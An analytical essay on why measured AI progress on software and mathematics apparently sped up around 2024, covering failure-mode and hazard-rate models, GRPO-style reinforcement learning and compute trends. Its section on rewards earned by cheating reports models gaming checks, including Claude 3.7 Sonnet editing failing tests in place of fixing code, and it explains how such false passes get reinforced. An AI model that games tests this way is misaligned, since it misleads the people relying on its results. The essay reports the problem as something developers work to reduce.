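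The lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the ECI is also 1.3 times, but that interval doesn't allow for the possibility that newer benchmarks favour reasoning models, so the true lower limit could be smaller.

A real speed-up in AI progress on mathematics and software is therefore likely, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 2. There is less reason to believe that AI progress in general sped up as much, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can check.

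## Progress as the removal of failure modes: a simple model

Explanations for the speed-up are easier to compare with a model of why progress was steady before it. One informal proposal starts from how developers choose what to work on. An AI model fails tasks for many reasons, such as misreading an error message, repeating a command that has already failed or forgetting an earlier decision. Each recurring reason is a failure mode. Developers work first on the failure modes that cause the most failures, so each new release mostly fails in rarer ways than the one before.

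The most common failures are the ones that keep the time horizon short. A failure that occurs about once per ten minutes of human work ruins almost every one-hour task, while one that occurs once per 40 hours hardly matters until the model can attempt tasks of that length. Developers therefore have little reason to fix the rarer failure first.

### Why the horizon doubles at a steady pace

The model ranks failure modes from most to least common and assumes that each is rarer than the one before by the same proportion, so the i-th has frequency A·r^i, where r lies between 0 and 1. With each release, developers fix the n most common failure modes that remain. The time horizon is inversely proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining failures, so halving that frequency doubles the horizon.

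Once developers have fixed the first s failure modes, the remaining error is the sum of a geometric series:

E(s) = A·r^(s+1) + A·r^(s+2) + … = A·r^(s+1) / (1 − r).

The next release raises s by n and so multiplies the error by r^n. The horizon therefore grows by the factor 1/r^n with every release, however many failures developers have already fixed. Growth by a constant factor is exponential, which is the pattern METR found. If releases come every Δ months, the doubling time in months is

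D = Δ·ln 2 / (n·ln(1/r)).

As an illustration, take a release every three months and failure modes that are each 10% rarer than the last, so that r = 0.90. A doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, then requires about 2.8 fixes per release. Any of three changes would cut it to four months:

| | Fixes per release (n) | Ratio of frequencies (r) | Months between releases (Δ) | Doubling time |
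|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.8 | 0.90 | 3 | 7 months |
| Faster fixing | 4.9 | 0.90 | 3 | 4 months |
| Shorter tail | 2.8 | 0.83 | 3 | 4 months |
| More frequent releases | 2.8 | 0.90 | 1.7 | 4 months |

Training on checkable rewards could raise n, and better generalisation could lower r. About half of the remaining error comes from the seven most common failure modes when r = 0.90, and from the four most common when r = 0.83.

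More frequent releases matter less than the table suggests. If a developer fixes failures at a constant monthly rate, releasing twice as often halves n and leaves the doubling time unchanged. More frequent releases shorten the doubling time only if they help the developer find or fix failures sooner.

The doubling time alone can't show which change occurred, because it depends only on the combination n·ln(1/r)/Δ. The separate values of n and r depend on how finely failure modes are defined, so no one could check the figure of 2.8 fixes by counting. Splitting every failure mode into two narrower ones, for example, would double n and raise r from 0.90 to about 0.95, but leave the doubling time the same.

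A sudden shortening of the tail could also make the horizon jump before the faster trend begins, whereas faster fixing changes only the slope. Suppose r falls from 0.90 to 0.83 while the most common remaining failure keeps its frequency. The total remaining error drops from 10 times that frequency to about 6 times, so the horizon immediately becomes about 1.7 times as long.

Epoch AI found a jump of nearly 5 ECI points when it fitted reasoning models separately. By its rule of thumb, that corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. This is slight evidence for a shorter tail, but longer reasoning could also cause a one-off jump, and the choice of benchmarks may have exaggerated the jump Epoch found.

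### From errors per step to length of task

The failure-mode model needs some reason why halving the error should double the horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple one. He treats a task as a series of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, with the same chance of failure in each minute of human working time. In statistics, the rate of failure at a given moment, among attempts that have survived until then, is called the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

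S(t) = e^(−λt).

Radioactive decay follows the same law, and the 50% time horizon corresponds to the half-life, ln 2 / λ. Halving the hazard rate λ therefore doubles the horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord drew this curve over Kwa and colleagues' published success rates. He judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, although it has one adjustable parameter per AI model instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison.

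The same reasoning works with steps instead of minutes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p. It completes t steps with probability p^t, so the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
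| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

At high accuracy, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is close to 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task the model can complete. The next doubling needs only another quarter of a percentage point. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tasks seem to level off. This doesn't explain why the doubling time shortened in 2024, because the error rate would have had to halve faster than before.

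The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with an exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, the chance that it had made no mistakes had fallen below 50%.

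Accuracy per turn fell as the exercise went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models' earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. Planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns increased models' errors at turn 100. Larger models handled long text better, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of the text. Alternatively, the models may have been less influenced by earlier turns because the record omitted their earlier reasoning. Hiding previous turns from models without reasoning also reduced the problem.

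Reasoning greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed after a handful of steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. With accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If the error rate per step were constant, these results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

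These results show how one change in training can remove many errors at once, which could cause a sudden jump in progress. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than software work. Sinha and colleagues say improving on their exercise is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks.

### Error repair and heavier tails

The assumption that every error is fatal fits a model that never checks its work. Suppose instead that a model makes errors at rate ε and repairs a share c of them. Only the unrepaired errors end the attempt, so the horizon is proportional to 1/(ε(1 − c)). If the repaired share rises from 50% to 90%, the horizon becomes five times as long even though the error rate stays the same.

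A single improvement in repair causes a jump, while continuing improvement makes the trend steeper. If the share of errors left unrepaired halved about every nine months, that alone would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about four months. The failure-mode model could formally account for repair by counting only unrepaired errors, but better repair reduces many kinds of failure at once, which doesn't fit the picture of developers removing failure modes one by one.

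Some evidence suggests that repair has improved. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by another model, and concluded that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. They also saw large improvements in tool use, which fits the removal of common failures. The sample is too small to show how much either change contributed to the trend.

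The assumed distribution of failures also matters. Failure frequencies might follow a power law, as word frequencies in ordinary text roughly do. The frequency of the i-th failure mode would then be proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, and rare failures would account for much more of the total error.

With a = 2, the error that remains after s fixes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the horizon is roughly proportional to s. After 100 fixes, doubling the horizon takes another 100, and the next doubling takes 200. At a constant pace of fixing, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The horizon also grows more slowly than exponentially for other values of a.

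METR's data show no such slowdown. Either the frequencies fall exponentially, or developers have fixed failures at an exponentially growing pace. The second is plausible because the computing power and data used in training have also grown roughly exponentially. With a = 2, the total number of fixes would have had to double every seven months before the speed-up and every four months after it. Faster growth in resources could then explain the speed-up without any new method of fixing failures.

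### The ratio of 80% to 50% horizons

Ord's model predicts that, with a constant hazard, an agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, however capable the agent is. Changes in n, r or Δ affect only the hazard, so they don't change this ratio. Comparing the predicted ratio with METR's results can therefore test whether one failure rate describes a whole set of tasks, but not which change caused the speed-up.

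In METR's logistic formula the ratio is 4^(−1/β), where β is the slope of a model's success curve, so a shallower curve gives a lower ratio. Ord gives horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratios for Grok 4, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, and the Opus 4.6 ratio follows from figures in METR's March 2026 analysis.

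| | METR's tasks | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | prediction | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | first suite | 0.25 |
| Grok 4 | first suite | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | first suite | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | first suite | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | revised suite | 0.10 |

The measured ratios are below the prediction, but they are very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. In METR's fitting procedure, these failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to more than two hours. The ratio more than doubled, to at least 0.22, although the results on longer tasks were unchanged.

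Errors in the human times also push the ratio down. When METR roughly corrected for them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. On the first suite, the fitting mistake that METR later corrected would also have lowered the 80% horizons.

The choice of statistical model matters even more. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his statistical model also allowed for such differences, but gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates. He suspected Moss's result was so low because it included tasks whose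 human times were only estimates.

Despite the low values for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, there is little evidence that newer models have become less reliable relative to their 50% horizons. The ratio followed no consistent trend before Opus 4.5, and Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the two horizons, 204 days at 80% and 207 at 50%. METR also found that giving all models the same slope, and therefore the same ratio, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than estimating a slope for each model. Many of the differences between models in the table may therefore be noise. Even the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is so uncertain that a METR researcher wrote that he could not tell whether it was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

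### Falling hazards or uneven tasks

A ratio below 0.32 could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which survival analysis uses for hazards that change over time:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls during the task if κ < 1 and rises if κ > 1. Hamilton estimated κ below 1 for every AI model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, the ratio of the horizons would be 0.15. His curve and METR's logistic curve fitted the data about equally well.

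Ord therefore abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He observed that κ had changed little as models improved, and that progress had come from a lower hazard at every stage of a task. If so, the failure-mode model needs only a small adjustment. At κ = 0.6, halving the hazard would multiply the horizon by 3.2 instead of 2. The adjustment would shorten the predicted doubling times before and after 2024 by the same factor, so it couldn't explain the speed-up.

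However, a curve of this shape can also arise when the hazard is constant within every task but differs between tasks, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 30 hours. Most failures on short tasks then come from the hard group, and almost all successes on long tasks come from the easy group. The agent's 80% horizon is about 42 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 3.6 hours, a ratio of 0.19, even though the hazard never falls during a task.

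Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. Any logistic success curve with a ratio of 1/4 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, but tasks with rising hazards could produce exactly the same curve. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish the two cases, because the curve combines results from different tasks.

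Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence than the ratio does that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for AI models. METR usually gives a model six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had failed at random, with the same hazard on every task, all six attempts would have had the same outcome on only about 3 to 7% of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. They had the same outcome on about two-thirds. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of such sets of attempts were unanimous, compared with about 60% predicted if attempts were independent.

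Zhao used the agreement between pairs of attempts to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. On METR's first suite, the results for all five leading models were evidence against constant or falling hazards. On the revised suite, the evidence was mixed, and the evidence against constant or falling hazards disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

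Even where the result holds, it has two possible explanations. Errors may make later errors more likely, as in the running-total exercise, or difficulty for AI may grow faster than human working time. Distinguishing them would require testing the same task at several lengths.

Large differences in success rate between tasks are compatible with the failure-mode model if many failures come from missing skills instead of random slips. An AI system that lacks a skill fails every time a task requires it, so repeated attempts at that task give the same result. Longer tasks require more skills, so they are more likely to require one the system lacks. If missing skills are spread evenly across tasks, success still declines exponentially with task length, and the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon is still 0.32.

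A lower ratio would then suggest that missing skills are concentrated in certain kinds of task. This inference is tentative because measurement problems could account for much of the shortfall. If it is right, a single overall error rate hides large differences between kinds of task, and developers may be removing failures quickly in some and slowly in others. The 50% horizon could then double faster even if progress sped up on only some of the tasks.

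## Training on checkable rewards as a faster way to fix failures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's attempts, is the most obvious candidate for a method that lets developers fix more failures per release. The timing roughly fits, because developers began using it at scale in 2024. They started with very little compute, so some forecasters expected RLVR's contribution to fade once it took up a large share of training.

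### One training step

The best-documented algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expect the leading American developers to keep using variants of an older and more memory-hungry relative, PPO. One step of GRPO works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
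2. A program checks each attempt and assigns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the other attempts become less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a bug and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantages are

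pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The same number applies to every token in an attempt, so if a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the useful steps. This tends to even out over many attempts, because detours also appear in failures, while useful steps appear more often in successes. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

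If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the weights don't change. A task therefore teaches the model something only if some attempts pass and others fail. With 16 attempts, this happens about 81% of the time for a task with a 10% pass rate, 15% of the time at a 1% pass rate, and under 2% of the time at 0.1%. Very easy tasks are just as unhelpful as very hard ones, since a 99% pass rate also gives 15%.

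RLVR works best on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and it depends on earlier training to bring those tasks within reach. Developers have to keep replacing tasks as the model improves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got a higher final pass rate when they permanently dropped any problem the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time.

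### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed

OpenAI did not publish its method for o1. DeepSeek gave the first open demonstration in January 2025 with R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the worked examples it later used for R1. The experiment is still one of the clearest illustrations of what the method can do, though the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

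*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes a training run of 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended only on whether the final result was correct and the response followed the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer was scored.

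R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although the model wasn't rewarded for length. Accuracy jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. The model's gains therefore came from both training and longer reasoning, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how training on checkable rewards changes a model's behaviour. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after. They sorted the solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used a single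 approach in all 16.

About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies are not necessarily new, because the original model might have used them if given more attempts. A better test counts how many problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, this number usually fell after training, even as single attempts became more accurate. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, it rose from 34% to 51% of problems, while the success rate of single attempts rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

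RLVR therefore often fixes a failure by turning a good strategy that the model used occasionally into its usual one. This still counts fully as progress on the ECI and METR's time horizon, which mostly depend on how often ordinary attempts succeed.

### From a known failure to a fix

Suppose a coding model often reports that it has fixed a bug without running the program to check. To correct this, a developer can collect software projects with similar bugs and package each one as an environment, with tools for editing and running the code and hidden tests that pass only if the bug is gone. The developer then checks that the model succeeds on some attempts but not all, adds the environments to the next training run, and tests the trained model on projects it hasn't seen.

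Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires only a task and a way to check the result. The model finds solutions itself, so nobody has to explain why it fails or write good examples, as fine-tuning on examples requires. One check can also help correct several kinds of failure at once. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, every error that leaves the bug in place lowers the reward.

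When code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a test, the model sometimes edited the test instead of the code. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in the next release, Claude 4, with better environments, clearer reward signals and monitoring.

Developers can add many environments to the same run without needing a new pretrained model each time. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1 a few months earlier, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). In the simple failure-mode model, adding environments and reusing pretrained models would raise the number of fixes per release, which would have to rise by about three-quarters to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four. That seems plausible, but no developer has published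 a count of failures fixed per release, before or after 2024.

Good environments are hard to build. Patel and AJ say that, among other things, an environment must respond quickly, run for hours without crashing, stop the model from breaking out or overloading the machine, and reward exactly what the developer wants. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. They said that the first environments were for mathematics and coding, and that there was then strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and using the customer database Salesforce.

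The variety of training data appears to matter more than its volume. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three ways to add data. Adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks within an environment, then adding attempts at the same tasks. The best mix was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the usual practice of adding attempts.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that AI companies will come to prefer a small number of carefully built tasks over large numbers of generated ones. Mechanize's business is building such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

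### Would better environments cause a sudden jump?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks better reinforcement learning environments had already driven much of the progress since late 2024 and were therefore part of the existing trend. He disputes the argument, made by some people in 2025, that developers had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and that capabilities would leap once good ones arrived. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like breakthroughs to the people working on them, and progress would slow down without new ones.

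One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort would be diverted from other projects that were nearly as useful. Another is that AI models will soon build good environments themselves. He expects them to help gradually, long before they can do the job alone. A third is that companies had been botching their large training runs and would soon stop. He replies that even a fourfold gain in effective compute amounts to only about half a year of progress.

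Greenblatt expects spending on environments to become large. A company that spent $1 billion could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He guesses that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, so spending a similar amount on building the task would be reasonable.

Greenblatt's argument is about further jumps, and the ECI supports it so far, since the best score rose in a straight line through 2025 and into 2026. The 2024 break is harder to reconcile with his argument. He says reasoning models and reinforcement learning probably made progress somewhat faster in 2025, but he doesn't consider this a massive break in the trend. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.85 times the earlier pace is more than "somewhat" faster, though the lower end of its interval, 1.3 times, would fit his description. If a switch to RLVR did cause the break, steady improvements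 in environments since then may have sustained the new pace.

### Rewards earned by cheating

The update in GRPO depends only on the reward, so a false success counts as much as a real one. In the earlier example, suppose one of the two passing attempts repaired the bug and the other deleted the failing test, which is an example of what researchers call reward hacking. Both have an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both more likely. If the task is so hard that only the cheating attempt passes, its advantage rises to +2.65.

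The problem is much older than language models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot arm according to the height of the bottom face of a red block, hoping the arm would learn to stack the block on a blue one. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down instead. With language models, the possible tricks are far more varied, and developers often discover a loophole only after the model has used it.

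DeepSeek graded mathematics and code with fixed rules because, in its experience, large-scale training led the model to exploit a neural network used as a grader. It used a neural grader for less clear-cut qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. Models can exploit rule-based grading too, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it edited tests. The people Epoch AI interviewed consistently said that a good environment resists such exploits.

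Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training problems that the company used AI monitoring tools to find, and concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning needs "increasing care".

Reward hacking weakens the case that RLVR speeds up fixing failures, because training in an environment can remove some failure modes and create another. Counting environments would then overstate the net number of fixes per release. Reward hacking can also make progress look faster than it is if a benchmark has the same loopholes as the training environments. METR's main method counts detected cheating as failure, so reward hacking would inflate its horizons only where METR missed the cheating.

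### How performance rises with compute

In pretraining, researchers have long been able to predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar rule for reinforcement learning, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

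R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their best recipe had a B of about 2, which gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
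|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, where most of the gain comes within less than a tenfold increase in compute and further progress then requires raising the performance ceiling.

Several changes raised the performance ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 with one common version of the algorithm. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to better results later. A larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who keeps improving the base model, the environments and the training software may therefore never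 reach the point where any one curve flattens.

Some runs may not level off so clearly. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, almost twice the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while a run that also included programming problems levelled off. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be partly chance. Both rules predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

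### How little each attempt teaches

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. In pretraining, the model receives the right answer after every token, which provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. Reinforcement learning with a pass or fail result provides at most one bit per attempt, and less when the outcome is predictable, such as about 0.08 bits when the pass rate is 1% or 99%.

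A 10,000-token attempt therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token attempt supplies at most 0.000001. Ord estimates that the shift to this kind of training cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and he expects the loss to grow as developers train on longer tasks.

He gives several reasons to put less weight on the argument. Partial credit can supply more than one bit. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. Some information is also more useful than other information. A model gains little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on an internet forum, but it nearly always benefits from knowing whether it solved the task.

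R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct, which is less than a megabyte. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's pretraining text supplied about four million megabytes. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. This makes sense if pretraining had already given the model most of the necessary skills and the rewards mainly taught it which ones to use, as the experiment by Cheng and colleagues also suggests. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning produces large improvements on a narrow range of tasks, so his argument is more about whether the gains transfer to other tasks than about how fast developers can fix known failures.

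### Why longer tasks have not visibly slowed progress

A related worry is that each attempt takes longer as tasks get longer, so a model can complete fewer attempts with the same compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and AJ expected this to slow training as a whole. Patel later offered a prize for the best explanation of why progress hadn't slowed more.

Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* gives three possible answers. The first is that developers may be using their computing power much more efficiently. Goedecke suspects that the efficiency of such complex software depends more on avoiding bad mistakes than on brilliant ideas. He cites a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small values in a number format too imprecise for the purpose. The precision fix that Khatri and colleagues tested supports this explanation, since it was a small technical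 change with a large effect.

Goedecke also suggests that people can't easily tell how fast intelligence is growing once models approach their own level, so progress might have slowed without anyone noticing. That could explain a mistaken impression of the pace of progress, but it doesn't explain the trends in the ECI or METR's horizons, which measure performance on tasks.

His third answer is that success on long tasks depends partly on traits other than intelligence. In one well-known experiment, he says, models failed at large versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because they did not attempt a solution once they had determined that it would take hundreds of moves. Training on longer tasks may have made models more likely to keep going. This would fix a very common failure and could lengthen the time horizon considerably without much extra compute.

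Rapid growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning could also have hidden the effect of longer attempts needing more compute. If horizons grow eightfold a year and the compute per attempt grows in proportion, a fourfold yearly increase in total compute would halve the number of attempts possible at the longest tasks each year. If total compute instead grows tenfold in a few months, the number of possible attempts would rise over that period. This calculation is rough, because models may need fewer tokens for the same task as they improve, and training on shorter tasks may help with longer ones.

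### The case for a temporary boost

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for RLVR on o3 as it had on o1 four months earlier, and Khatri and colleagues note a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Such large increases were possible because the starting amounts were tiny. Growth can't continue at that pace, which is the basis of the argument that RLVR gave progress only a temporary boost.

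Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in May 2025 that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million. That was about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model, but the reinforcement learning used less than 1% of the compute in the largest training runs of the time. Khatri and colleagues give a lower share for R1-Zero, 3.75% of pretraining. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

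Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year, while the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning started with 1% of the compute used in the largest runs, it would catch up with them in about ten months. After that, it could grow no faster than training as a whole, so its growth on a logarithmic scale would drop to a fifth of the earlier rate. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, its contribution to progress would also drop to a fifth.

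Epoch AI expected growth in compute for reasoning training to slow within about a year, and said progress in reasoning models might slow too. Early in 2026, some forecasters predicted that METR's time horizons would start growing more slowly that year and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Models would keep their earlier gains. For example, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about 11 times as long as two years of doubling every seven. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected a smaller lasting effect, equal to less than a year of progress at the long-run rate, because reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had almost caught up with pretraining.

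Leading developers do not publish how much of their compute now goes to reinforcement learning, so the size of the remaining headroom is uncertain. A few other figures are available:

- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a share of 17% for one complete model-building project, excluding some data generation, and expects the share to grow.
- Cursor used more compute on later training of Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, it puts additional training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the total.
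- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best division of a fixed budget. For a tiny model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on another developer's open model, so its figure is weak evidence about companies that pretrain their own. The other two figures suggest that it makes sense to increase reinforcement learning's share for a while. But the share can't exceed 100%, so a developer already at 17% can increase it less than sixfold, and one at 32% only about threefold.

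### The predicted slowdown and the results of 2026

The ECI record kept up its faster pace until June 2026. There was also an early sign that progress on software tasks was not slowing. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that her mid-January software forecasts for the year already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the pace had dropped back to 8.3 points a year at the start of 2026, the record in June would have been about 160. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159 to 166, so even a sudden return to the old pace is just within the margin of error. A gradual slowdown, or one that began in the summer, would be even harder to detect. METR's horizons can't show whether the pace has slowed, because the strongest models have reached the limit of its task suite.

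Still, the simplest version of the argument implied that growth in reinforcement learning would reach its limit by about mid-2026, and no slowdown had appeared by then. The limit may have been further away, if leading developers were still spending only a small share of their compute on reinforcement learning. Developers may also have learned to get more from each unit of compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, substantial efficiency gains since o1 and o3 are likely, but there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of training recipes shows that such gains are possible.

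A third possibility is that growth in compute for reinforcement learning did slow, but other sources of progress made up for it. Larger pretrained models would let each later training run achieve more, and better environments would expose new failures to fix. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case a limit on compute would matter less. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

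The steady ECI therefore counts against the idea that a one-off expansion of RLVR compute explains the whole speed-up. It is compatible with RLVR lastingly speeding up how developers fix failures, provided they keep finding new tasks that a program can check.

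## Better generalisation as a shorter tail of failures

If fixing one failure also removes others that nobody worked on, AI progress can speed up even when developers fix failures no faster than before. Suppose a company trains a coding model to run its program before reporting success. The model might learn only that, which removes one failure mode. Or it might learn to check its work in general, and also stop producing spreadsheets with broken formulas, even though the company never trained it on spreadsheets. In the simple failure-mode model, learning the broader lesson corresponds to a lower r, so each round of fixes removes a larger share of the remaining error.

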